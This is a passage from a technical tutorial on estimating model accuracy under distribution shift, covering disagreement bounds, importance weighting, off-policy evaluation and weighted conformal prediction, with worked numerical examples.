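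target error of h = source error of h + Δ(h, y\*).

The last term is unknown because it involves the true target outcomes. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y\* with a *critic*, a classifier trained to agree with h on the source and disagree with it as much as possible on the target. A critic that does both shows how the true outcomes could match h's predictions on the source even if h is mostly wrong on the target. They argue that if even the best critic disagrees with h only a little on the target, h is probably still accurate there.

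Their theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the target error is at most

measured source error + measured Δ(h, critic) + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)),

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target cases used for the measurements. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 cases of each kind and δ = 0.01, it adds 3.4 points. Some of their test sets had only 68 target cases, for which it adds at least 18 points.

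The bound is "almost" provable because it requires that Δ(h, y\*) is no larger than Δ(h, critic), meaning that the truth is no worse for h than the worst critic found in training. Rosenfeld and Garg note that, apart from sampling error, this condition is equivalent to the bound itself, so the bound is no more certain than the condition. They defend the condition by arguing that the critic is chosen to make h look bad, whereas the true outcomes are not. They also restrict the critics to linear functions of features the network has already learned, and cite evidence that such functions can predict well even after large shifts.

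In the news example, there are four possible critics, because a critic can only depend on x. The one whose disagreement with the classifier rises most from source to target disagrees only when x = 1. It disagrees on 78% of the target and 60% of the source, so Δ is 0.18 and the bound is 20% + 18% = 38%, ignoring sampling error. This bound is valid under both label shift and covariate shift. It would fail if the chance of yes when coverage leans towards yes fell to 40%, because the classifier would then be wrong on at least 0.78 × 60% = 46.8% of the target.

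The example of odd and even numbers is more extreme. If the classifier always answers no and the critics are threshold rules, no critic can disagree with it more often on even numbers than on odd ones. The bound is then 0%, but in world B the classifier is wrong on every target input.

Rosenfeld and Garg also identified a practical case where their condition is likely to fail. *Domain-adversarial* training deliberately makes source and target inputs indistinguishable by their features. A critic with discrepancy Δ could be used to distinguish them with an accuracy of (1 + Δ)/2. If training limits the accuracy of doing so to 55%, no critic can exceed a discrepancy of 0.10, however good or bad the classifier is. In their tests, the bound held for 99% of shifts with other kinds of training, but only 75% with domain-adversarial training.

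### How the methods compare

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, pointed out a conflict in the critic's training. Where source and target inputs look alike, the critic has to both agree and disagree with the classifier, which makes it more pessimistic than necessary. They therefore give less weight to disagreement on target inputs that resemble source inputs. This further assumes that the classifier is wrong no more often on such inputs in the target than in the source. The assumption would fail in the case of the new central bank governor, because the correct answers to familiar questions would have changed.

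They compared the methods on ten image datasets and one set of online comments. The figures below exclude domain-adversarial training. The last column is the share of shifts for which the estimated accuracy was no higher than the true accuracy.

| Method | Average error (points) | Did not overstate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 16% |
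| ATC | 6.6 | 29% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 7.0 | 25% |
| Disagreement discrepancy | 15.3 | 99% |
| ODD | 11.9 | 93% |

*Confidence optimal transport* compares the model's predicted probabilities on the target with the outcome frequencies in the source. The first four methods are meant to estimate the true accuracy, so they should overstate it about half the time, but they overstated it for at least 71% of shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg tried to make these methods more cautious by adjusting them on all datasets but one. On the remaining dataset, the adjusted methods were less cautious than intended and had larger average errors than the disagreement bound. Both bounds in the table had an intended failure rate of 1%, but ODD failed on about 7% of the shifts, although usually by a small amount.

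A random audit with n labels has an average error of at most about 40/√n points, so an audit with 36 labels would be as accurate as ATC was on average across these shifts. On the re-collected ImageNet photographs, where ATC was off by 0.8 points, an audit would need about 2,500 labels to match it. ATC can therefore save a lot of labelling, but a user without labels doesn't know how large its error is on their data.

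A larger independent comparison by Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, covers ten methods, 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. Since many methods produce only a score, the researchers measured how well each method ranked the models on a dataset. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that the ranking is upside down. Some of their results were:

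| Dataset and shift | ATC | Agreement on the line | Optimal transport with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (artificial blur, noise and so on) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 (re-collected photographs) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds (misleading background) | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| CheXpert (X-rays of women who are ill) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

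Yu and colleagues counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeded 0.7. Agreement on the line was effective on 20 datasets and ATC on 19. On three datasets, no method was. Earlier research mostly tested on artificial corruptions, where many of the methods do well, and some of it compared only models with the same architecture, which makes high correlations easier to achieve.

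The worst results were for subgroups that contradict a pattern in the training data. In the CelebA collection of faces, most people with blond hair are women, and models learn to confidently label blond men as not blond. A method that treats confidence as a sign of accuracy then gives the highest ratings to the models that have learned the misleading pattern most thoroughly. When Yu and colleagues tested subgroups without such a pattern, the methods worked normally.

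There is no general rule for choosing a method. *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (2026) looks for signs of robustness in a network's weights and activations, and finds that the best predictor of robustness differs between architectures and training strategies. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that average confidence becomes a less accurate estimate of performance as the mix of predicted labels moves away from the training mix. Estimates from an alternative method that uses the training labels as its reference mostly stayed within 10 points of the true value.

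### Language models

Much of the label-free research on language models tries to identify individual wrong answers. *Circe* (2026) tests this on four benchmarks, using internal signals from Llama3-8B-Instruct. It measures the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, which is 50% for guessing. Two detectors that other researchers had trained with labels scored only 46% to 58%, although one was trained on labelled answers to the questions in one of the benchmarks. Three methods that use no labels scored above 55% on every benchmark. Even a perfect score would not reveal the model's accuracy, because it shows only that the right answers rank above the wrong ones, not where the cutoff between them lies.

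*Operadic consistency* (2026) estimates a model's accuracy on a whole dataset by computing a consistency score from the model's own answers and converting it to an accuracy with a straight line. In a test with twelve language models, a line fitted to eleven of them predicted the accuracy of the twelfth to within about 3 points on average. But fitting the line requires the true accuracies of the other eleven models on the same dataset. Unless these are already published, the analyst has to obtain labels for the dataset, and could use those labels to grade the twelfth model directly.

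## Importance weighting

The firm in the running example has many past questions with known answers, but next year's questions will be a different mix. If only the mix changes, the firm can correct for this by giving more weight to past questions of the kinds that will be more common next year. This method, called *importance weighting*, estimates the loss on the target distribution without any target outcomes, although the estimate can be much less precise than one would expect from the number of labels.

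### The weighting identity

Write p_S(x) and p_T(x) for the probability of input x in the source and in the target. The weight of x is w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x). The risk of a predictor f on the target distribution is

R_T(f) = Σ p_T(x) · E_T[ℓ | x],

where E_T[ℓ | x] is the expected loss on input x in the target. Under covariate shift, the outcome has the same distribution given x in both places, so we can replace E_T[ℓ | x] with E_S[ℓ | x]. If p_S(x) is above zero wherever p_T(x) is, we can also replace p_T(x) with p_S(x)w(x). The result is

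R_T(f) = Σ p_S(x) · w(x) · E_S[ℓ | x] = E_S[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)].

The right-hand side is an average over source cases, for which the firm has labels.

The second condition is called *overlap*. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) point out in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that weighting can't be applied without it, and that the source typically doesn't cover the target when inputs have many features. The earlier example of odd and even numbers satisfied covariate shift but had no overlap.

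When the target is a fixed set, p_T(x) is the share of the N inputs that equal x. The weighted average then estimates the expected value of L given those inputs. L itself will differ a little from this value because the outcomes are still uncertain.

### Two estimators and the effective sample size

Suppose 90% of past questions are easy and 10% are hard, while next year's are split evenly. The model's error rate is 5% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones. Its source error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%, and its target error is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%.

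The weight is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for an easy question and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a hard one. The *plain* estimator averages the weighted losses of n labelled source cases:

R̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓᵢ.

Its expected value is 0.9 × 0.56 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 30% = 17.5%, as it should be. It is unbiased for any n, and its variance is

(E_S[w²ℓ²] − R_T²)/n.

The *self-normalised* estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

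R̃ = Σ w(xᵢ) ℓᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ).

The self-normalised estimator has a bias of order 1/n, but it is often more precise than the plain estimator. If a predictor is always wrong, the plain estimator returns the average weight in the sample, which might be 0.8 or 1.3, while the self-normalised one returns exactly 1. The self-normalised estimator also works when the analyst knows the weights only up to a constant factor. Its variance is approximately E_S[w²(ℓ − R_T)²]/n.

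If the size of the weights had nothing to do with how much the losses vary, this variance would be E_S[w²] times what n labels from the target would give. The usual measure of *effective sample size* is therefore

n / E_S[w²].

In the example, E_S[w²] = 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5² ≈ 2.78, so 1,000 source labels are worth about 360 target labels. The value falls quickly as hard questions become rarer in the source:

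| Hard questions in the source | Weight of a hard question | Effective size of 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 5 | 360 |
| 1% | 50 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 4 |

These figures are a rule of thumb. Here the questions with large weights also have the most variable losses, so the formula overstates how many target labels the sample is equivalent to. In the 10% case, 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 200 target labels with the plain estimator, using the exact variance formula, and about 250 with the self-normalised estimator, using the approximate one.

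In the last row, a sample of 1,000 contains one hard question on average, and about three quarters of such samples contain no hard question that the model got wrong. For those samples, the plain estimate is about 2.5%, while the true error is 17.5%. The estimate is unbiased only because each wrong answer on a hard question adds 50 percentage points to it.

This problem may not be visible in the sample. If the sample contains no hard questions, which happens 37% of the time, all its weights are equal and the effective sample size computed from them is the full 1,000. Computing E_S[w²] from the target inputs is safer, because E_S[w²] equals E_T[w], the average weight over the target. Half of next year's questions have a weight of 500, so that average is about 250, and the firm can see the problem before it looks at any labels.

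### Guarantees for one predictor and for a class

If the weights never exceed M and the loss is between 0 and 1, each weighted loss is between 0 and M. Hoeffding's inequality then applies with an error M times as large as before. For a predictor chosen without using these labels, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T ≤ R̂ + M √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With M = 5, 1,000 labels and 95% confidence, the error term is 0.19, compared with 0.04 for 1,000 random target labels.

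Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, prove a sharper bound that depends mainly on the average squared weight:

R_T ≤ R̂ + 2M ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E_S[w²] ln(1/δ) / n).

In the example, this reduces the error term to 0.14. As with a random audit, the predictor's complexity plays no part.

A learner who picks the best of K predictors using the weighted labels has to replace ln(1/δ) with ln K + ln(1/δ). For 1,000 candidates, the error term rises from 0.14 to 0.27. For an infinite class of yes/no classifiers with VC dimension d, Cortes and colleagues prove that, for every predictor in the class at once,

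R_T ≤ R̂ + 2^(5/4) √E_S[w²] · ((d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) / n)^(3/8).

The term d ln(2en/d) arises from searching the class, and the bound for one fixed predictor has no such term. With d = 10 and the same 1,000 labels, the error term is 1.4, which makes the bound useless because the loss can't exceed 1. Reducing the error term to 0.14 takes about a million labels. Part of this increase comes from the exponent, which is 3/8 rather than the 1/2 in the bounds above because this bound allows weights with no upper limit.

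Unbounded weights are common. In *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi gives the example of two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 0.05. They are almost identical, but the weight grows without limit as x increases, so no finite M bounds it. The huge weights belong to inputs that practically never occur, so the average squared weight is only about 1.0025, and a thousand source labels are about as useful as 997 target labels.

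Differences in spread can be more harmful. When both distributions are normal, the average squared weight is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues trained classifiers with importance weights on mixtures of normal distributions. Learning succeeded when the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, but at 0.3 times the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training cases, because a few extreme cases with very large weights largely determined which classifier looked best.

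A learner doesn't need weighting if the weights are at most M and the class contains a perfect rule. Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, use the fact that the target error is then at most M times the source error. With M = 5, a rule with a source error of 1% has a target error of at most 5%. To guarantee a given target error, the learner has to aim for a source error M times smaller, which takes roughly M times as many labels. This doesn't contradict the hard case of Ben-David and Urner, in which the density ratio was at most 2, because no rule in their class fitted the source.

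### How fast the required sample grows

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the target from the source is the average logarithm of the weight over target inputs,

D = E_T[ln w(X)].

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that when ln w(X) usually stays close to this average, a sample of about e^D is necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, with either the plain or the self-normalised estimator.

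One of their examples is equivalent to an input with 100 independent yes/no features, each of which is yes 50% of the time in the source and 70% of the time in the target. Each feature adds about 0.082 to the divergence, so D is about 8.2 and e^D is about 3,700. With 200 such features, D doubles and e^D rises to about 14 million. A small shift in each feature can therefore make weighting impractical when there are many features. (The threshold is not sharp. With 100 features, ln w(X) has a standard deviation of 3.9, so the sample size needed could easily be 50 times higher or lower than 3,700.)

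The average squared weight gives a more pessimistic answer for the 100 features. It is 1.16¹⁰⁰, or about 2.8 million, so a million source labels would have an effective sample size below 1. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that e^D is never larger than the average squared weight, which can be infinite even when D is finite. Extremely rare, extremely large weights can dominate the variance even if most samples contain none of them and give a reasonable estimate. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives minimum sample sizes from both measures.

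The divergence can also underestimate the sample size needed. For the source with 0.1% hard questions, e^D is about 16, but fewer than 2% of samples of 16 questions contain a hard one. The theorem's condition fails here because ln w(X) takes two very different values, each on half of the target.

Analysts often judge an estimate by its estimated standard error, which Chatterjee and Diaconis show to be unreliable. They simulated the 100-feature example with samples of up to a million, and the estimated standard error was fairly small throughout, even when the actual error was large, because a sample without the important cases contains little sign that they exist. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest drawing many samples, calculating the largest weight's share of the total weight in each, and averaging those shares. If the average is below about 1%, the sample is probably large enough. The calculation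 uses only inputs, so a firm with plenty of unlabelled past questions can do it without more labels.

### Estimating the weights

So far we have assumed that the weights are known, but analysts usually estimate them from unlabelled inputs. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) describes three ways to do this.

One way to estimate the importance weights is to mix source and target inputs and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the mixture has equal numbers of each, and the classifier gives an input a probability η of coming from the target, the estimated weight is η/(1 − η). When η is close to 1, a small error in η changes the weight a lot. For example, raising η from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the weight from 49 to 99.

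The second way is to estimate the two distributions separately and divide one by the other, which works badly with many features. The third, *kernel mean matching*, is to find weights that make the weighted source inputs resemble the target inputs on average, according to a chosen measure of similarity. The analyst sets an upper limit on the weights, which prevents a few cases from dominating.

No method can find good weights where the source has almost no cases. Laghuvarapu and colleagues therefore also propose a version that leaves out target inputs that have too few similar source inputs. The resulting error estimate applies only to the remaining inputs, and the model may do worse on the ones left out.

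### Clipping

Another way to control large weights is *clipping*, which replaces every weight above a threshold θ with θ. In the case with 0.1% hard questions, a threshold of 50 reduces the standard deviation of the plain estimate from 27 points to 2.8, but it also lowers the average estimate to 4%, when the true error is 17.5%. Without renormalisation, clipping can only lower the expected estimate, so it makes predictors look better than they are.

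Clipping can still be worthwhile in learning. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Covariate and Target Shifts* (2022) cites a proof that clipped weights are close to optimal for one standard kind of regression if the average squared weight is bounded. In an experiment by Cortes and colleagues, clipping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. Learning was faster when they grouped cases by weight and gave each case its group's average weight.

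### Doubly robust correction

An analyst who can predict losses as well as estimate weights can combine the two. Let m(x) be a prediction of the loss on input x, fitted on separate data. The *doubly robust* estimate is

(average of m(x) over the target inputs) + (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)(ℓᵢ − m(xᵢ)),

where the sum runs over labelled source cases. It has the same form as prediction-powered inference, except that the corrections come from the source and need weights. If ŵ is the estimated weight, the bias is

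E_S[(ŵ(X) − w(X)) · (ℓ − m(X))].

This is zero if either the weights or the predicted losses are right, and small if both are nearly right.

Suppose, in the original example with 10% hard questions, the analyst estimates the weight of a hard question as 4 instead of 5, and predicts an error of 25% on hard questions instead of 30%. The figures for easy questions are correct. Weighting alone gives 14.5% on average, and the predicted losses alone give 15%. The doubly robust estimate averages 17%, close to the true error of 17.5%. All three estimates depend on the assumption of covariate shift.

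### Weighting on chosen slices

*Mandoline*, a method published by Mayee Chen, Karan Goel and colleagues in 2021, estimates weights from groups of cases called *slices* instead of directly from complicated inputs. The user writes simple rules that define the slices, such as "mentions an election" or "asks about a date more than six months away". The weights are based on how common each combination of slices is in the source and the target.

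Slice weights are averages of the full weights, so their average square is never larger and the effective sample size is never smaller. But the user has to assume that the average loss within each combination of slices is the same in the source and the target, which is a stronger assumption than covariate shift for the full inputs.

An example from Johansson and colleagues shows how importance weighting can fail. Each input has two features, a and b, each positive or negative, and the correct answer is yes when b is positive. The two features always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target, so a classifier that answers yes when a is negative is perfect on the source and always wrong on the target. If the only slice is whether a is positive, each slice value is as common in the target as in the source, so all the weights are 1 and the estimated target error is zero.

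### Weights for label shift

Under label shift, the weight depends on the outcome instead of the input. The weight w(y) is the frequency of y in the target divided by its frequency in the source. The target frequencies are unknown, but Lipton and colleagues estimate them from how often the classifier predicts each outcome.

In the earlier news coverage example, half of the past questions resolved yes, and label shift implied that 80% of next year's would. The weights are therefore 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for yes and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for no.

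If the firm instead assumes covariate shift, it weights past questions by their coverage. The weights are 0.78/0.60 = 1.3 when coverage leans towards yes and 0.22/0.40 = 0.55 when it leans towards no. The two sets of weights give the two error rates found earlier, 14% and 22.25%. Neither set is extreme, so a large effective sample size is not evidence that the firm has chosen the right kind of weight.

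### Why weights often have little effect on deep networks

Developers also use importance weights in training, by multiplying each case's loss by its weight. This clearly matters for a simple model that can't fit every case, because the weights determine which mistakes it makes. If the covariate shift assumption fails, weighting can make the model worse, as in Ben-David and colleagues' example.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights matter for networks that can fit all their training data. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with class weights from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, no clear relation remained. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted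 models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure uses majority votes over nine networks per weighting, which makes agreement somewhat more likely. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a language model to recognise paraphrases.

A short calculation suggests why. Call a case's *margin* how far it is on the correct side of the decision boundary. Once a network classifies every training case correctly, it can keep reducing its loss by scaling up its scores. At scale s, the loss of a case with margin m is roughly e^(−sm), and a weight w changes it to

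w · e^(−sm) = e^(−s(m − ln(w)/s)).

The weight therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln(w)/s. Even for a weight of 256, this reduction is only 5.5/s, which approaches zero as s grows. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that for linear classifiers and separable data, training converges to the boundary with the largest margin for any bounded weights. The weights affect only how fast it converges. If no boundary separates the data perfectly, the weights still affect which boundary training reaches.

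The argument depends on the loss falling exponentially with the margin. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes losses that fall more slowly, like (sm)^(−α). A weight then acts like dividing the margin by w^(1/α), and this effect doesn't shrink as s grows. Byrd and Lipton had found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, also restores some of the effect because it limits s, but that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not. They considered the penalty an unsatisfactory remedy because it makes the strength of the correction depend on an unrelated setting. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small project that repeated some of these experiments, reports similar results for L2 regularisation and dropout.

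More recent research has looked at when the weights still help. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on images of four digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the others. Without weights, it learned to distinguish the two common digits by step 40, but took until step 183 to distinguish the two rare ones. With weights, it had improved on all four by step 70. In a simplified model, they show that weighting makes the network learn common and rare classes at the same speed but doesn't change what it has learned by the end. Weighting can therefore help a developer who stops training early.

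Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied a common shortcut in which developers retrain only a network's last layer. This layer often can't fit all the retraining data, so weights still work, but the usual ones are too small. If the rarer of two classes has frequency π and there are δ features per training case, the weight that equalises the two classes' error rates in their model is

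r + (r − 1) · δ/(2π − δ), where r = (1 − π)/π.

With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the usual weight is r = 4 and the best weight is 7. If δ exceeds 2π, no weight equalises the error rates.

None of this affects the use of weights in assessment. A network that fits its training cases perfectly has almost no loss on them, so weighting those losses changes little. The finished network still makes mistakes on source cases kept out of training, and its losses on those cases are fixed, so the weights have their full effect on the average loss.

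### Logged decisions

Companies often want to use records of decisions made under an old rule to estimate how well a new one would have done. Suppose a website shows each visitor one of ten adverts, chosen at random, and records whether they click. *Off-policy evaluation* uses these records to estimate the click rate of a new rule, or *policy*, that chooses adverts based on what the site knows about the visitor.

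The weight of a record is the probability that the new policy would show that advert to that visitor, divided by the probability that the old policy would. If the new policy always picks one advert for a given visitor, its choice matches the old policy's in a tenth of the records. These have a weight of 10 and the rest 0. The average squared weight is 10, so 10,000 records give about as precise an estimate as 1,000 visits under the new policy. If the site recorded the probabilities it used, it doesn't have to estimate the weights.

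For this to work, visitors must respond to a given advert as they did before, and the old policy must sometimes have made each choice that the new one would make. The records don't need to cover any other choices. Cortes and colleagues mention that coverage is a problem in lending, because lenders know whether a customer repaid only if they granted the loan. If a bank rejected everyone with a credit score below 600, its records can show how a cutoff of 650 would have done, but not a cutoff of 550.

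Coverage is harder to achieve when a policy makes a series of decisions, because the weights multiply. With 20 decisions and two equally likely options for each, only about one record in a million matches a given series of choices.

*Off-policy learning* uses the records to find the best policy. With 100 types of visitor and ten adverts, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible policies. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, estimating all of them to a given accuracy takes about 63 times as many records as estimating one. The records must also cover the best policy's choices, which are not known in advance.

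Picking the policy with the highest estimate is risky when coverage is uneven. If the site showed an advert to one type of visitor only once, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and that visitor clicked, the click gets a weight of 1,000. Policies that show this advert to such visitors will look excellent.

A remedy known as *pessimism* is to subtract an error bound from each estimate before choosing. Write V(π) for the true value of policy π, V̂(π) for its estimate and b(π) for its error bound, and suppose that all the bounds hold at once. If π̂ is the policy with the highest V̂ − b and π\* is the best policy, then

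V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − b(π̂) ≥ V̂(π\*) − b(π\*) ≥ V(π\*) − 2b(π\*).

The chosen policy is therefore worse than the best policy by at most twice the best policy's error bound, b(π\*). Good coverage of the best policy is enough to keep this gap small, even if the records cover many other policies badly. But if the bank's best cutoff is 550, b(π\*) is large, and the bank has to start lending to some applicants with lower scores to find out how well that cutoff performs. If it approves a random 5% of them, each of those loans gets a weight of 20 when the bank evaluates a policy that would approve them all.

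## Conformal prediction under distribution shift

An estimate of the average loss doesn't show how far off any single prediction might be. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and others have developed since the 1990s, gives each new case a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. It works with any predictor, but its basic form assumes that the new cases are exchangeable with the labelled ones. Distribution shift usually breaks this assumption, but importance weights can sometimes correct for the shift.

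### Split conformal prediction

Suppose the firm in the running example also has a model that predicts how many seats a governing party will win in an election, and it wants intervals with 80% coverage. *Split conformal prediction* has four steps:

1. Fit the model on some past elections and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Use it to predict n other past elections, the *calibration sample*. Give each a *score* that measures how badly the prediction fits the outcome, such as the error in seats.
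3. Multiply the desired coverage, 1 − α, by n + 1 and round up to a whole number k. The threshold is the kth smallest score, or infinity if k is larger than n.
4. For a new election, include every outcome whose score would be at most the threshold.

If nine calibration elections have errors of 1, 2, …, 9 seats, then k = 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the threshold is 8 seats. For a new election where the model predicts 120 seats, the interval runs from 112 to 128 seats.

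The proof of coverage relies only on ranks. The set contains the true outcome exactly when the new election's score is at most the kth smallest calibration score. If there are no ties, this happens exactly when the new score is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so the probability of coverage is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and is 8/10 here. Ties can only increase this probability. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) note in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* that coverage without ties is also at most 1/(n + 1) above the target.

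As with a random audit, this proof does not depend on the model's complexity. A poor model makes the sets wider but does not reduce their coverage. If the nine errors had been 10, 20, … 90 seats, the interval would run from 40 to 200, and its coverage would still be 80%. For a yes/no question, the score can be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that always answers 50% then has a score of 0.5 every time, so each of its sets contains both yes and no, which is never wrong but is useless.

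Splitting the labelled cases means the model can't learn from those used for calibration. *Full conformal prediction* uses all the labelled cases for both training and calibration, but it has to refit the model for every candidate outcome of every new case.

An assessor can easily arrange exchangeability by labelling a random sample of the target cases. Suppose a model trained elsewhere has suggested diagnoses for a hospital's 10,000 scans, and radiologists establish the correct diagnosis for 999 of them, chosen at random. Using the 900th smallest of the 999 scores as the threshold gives sets of diagnoses with 90% coverage for the other 9,001 scans, however much the hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. The firm, by contrast, has no target outcomes in December, so it has to calibrate on past cases.

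### Weighting the calibration scores

Tibshirani and colleagues adapted the method to covariate shift. Each calibration score counts in proportion to its density ratio w(xᵢ), and the new case's own weight, w(x), counts as if it belonged to an infinite score. The threshold is the smallest calibration score t for which

Σ w(xᵢ) over the cases with scores up to t ≥ (1 − α) · (Σ w(xᵢ) + w(x)),

where the sum on the right runs over the whole calibration sample. If no score is large enough, the set is unbounded. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule.

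We can see why it works by imagining that we receive all n + 1 cases without knowing which is the new one. Under exchangeability, each is the new one with probability 1/(n + 1). Under covariate shift, the probability that case i is the new one is proportional to w(xᵢ), because that is the only factor by which the case's probability differs between the source and the target. The new score is therefore a random draw from the n + 1 scores with these probabilities. With probability at least 1 − α, it is at most their weighted (1 − α) quantile. The firm doesn't know the new score, so the rule treats it as infinite. This doesn't affect whether the set contains the true outcome, because raising a score that is already above a quantile doesn't move the quantile.

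Suppose a new party stood in the three elections with errors of 7, 8 and 9 seats, and next year such elections will be three times as common relative to the others. Each of these three has weight 3 and each of the other six has weight 1, so the calibration weights add up to 15. The scores up to 8 have a total weight of 12.

| New election | Total weight | 80% of the total | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
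| No weighting | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Weight 1 | 16 | 12.8 | 9 |
| Weight 3 | 18 | 14.4 | 9 |
| Weight 4 | 19 | 15.2 | none |

An election with weight 4 is of a kind even rarer in the past data relative to next year. The nine calibration scores have a total weight of only 15, less than the 15.2 required, so the set contains every possible number of seats.

In general, the set is unbounded when w(x) exceeds α/(1 − α) times the total calibration weight, which is a quarter of the total for 80% coverage and a nineteenth for 95%. An unbounded set is therefore a sign of poor overlap, meaning that the calibration sample contains too few cases like the new one relative to how common such cases are in the target. In the earlier example, where 0.1% of past questions and half of next year's were hard, a weighted average could look precise because the sample contained no hard questions, but a 90% conformal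 set for a hard question is unbounded unless the calibration sample contains at least nine of them. The weights depend only on the inputs, however, so the sets do not show whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a model on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter, and created a covariate shift by sampling the remaining cases with unequal probabilities. With a coverage target of 90%, ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of unshifted cases but 82.2% of shifted ones. With the exact weights, coverage of the shifted cases averaged 90.8%, though it varied more between trials because the effective sample size was smaller.

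The same approach works under label shift with weights that depend on the outcome. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits this extension to Podkopaev and Ramdas.

### What the coverage averages over

These guarantees are *marginal*, meaning they average over all the calibration samples the firm might have drawn and all the new cases it might face. Coverage may be lower given the calibration sample the firm actually drew, or for a particular kind of case.

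*Calibration-conditional coverage* is the coverage of the firm's actual threshold. For exchangeable cases without ties, it follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For the nine elections, its mean is 80% and its standard deviation is 12 points, and about one calibration sample in five gives coverage below 70%. With n calibration cases, the probability that the miss rate exceeds α + γ is at most exp(−2nγ²). A firm with 1,000 calibration cases can therefore aim for 93.9% coverage to be 95% confident of getting at least 90%.

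*Input-conditional coverage* would hold for every input separately. Marginal coverage is an average over inputs. If nine tenths of the source questions are easy, 95% coverage on easy questions and 45% on hard ones gives marginal coverage of 90%. If half of next year's questions are hard, overall coverage falls to 70%.

No method can guarantee input-conditional coverage without further assumptions, except with useless sets. If inputs vary continuously, any input lies in a region so small that the calibration sample almost certainly contains nothing from it. The outcomes in that region could be anything, so a method with this guarantee has to include each conceivable outcome there with probability close to 1 − α. The same argument applies to nearly every other input. (A method could also return all outcomes 90% of the time and none the rest of the time, which satisfies the guarantee without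 any data.)

Calibrating each group separately can achieve coverage within a few large groups. Each group needs at least four cases for 80% coverage, so the firm's three elections with a new party are too few.

For a fixed set of cases, the most relevant figure may be the share of misses across all of them. The misses are not independent, because all the prediction sets use the same threshold, and if it happens to be too low, it is too low for every set. For the hospital's 9,001 unlabelled scans, the expected share of misses is 10%, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, compared with 0.3 points if misses were independent. The hospital can therefore expect between about 8% and 12% of its prediction sets to miss. As in an audit, the only randomness is in which scans the radiologists labelled.

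### How many calibration cases weighting requires

Weighting makes calibration-conditional coverage more variable. Pournaderi (2026) proves in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that, if the weights never exceed B, the probability of a miss rate above α + γ is at most exp(−2nγ²/B²). With B = 4, a firm that wants to be 95% confident of 95% coverage would need about 9,600 calibration cases before this bound allowed bounded prediction sets. A bound that also uses the variance reduces this number to about 1,100.

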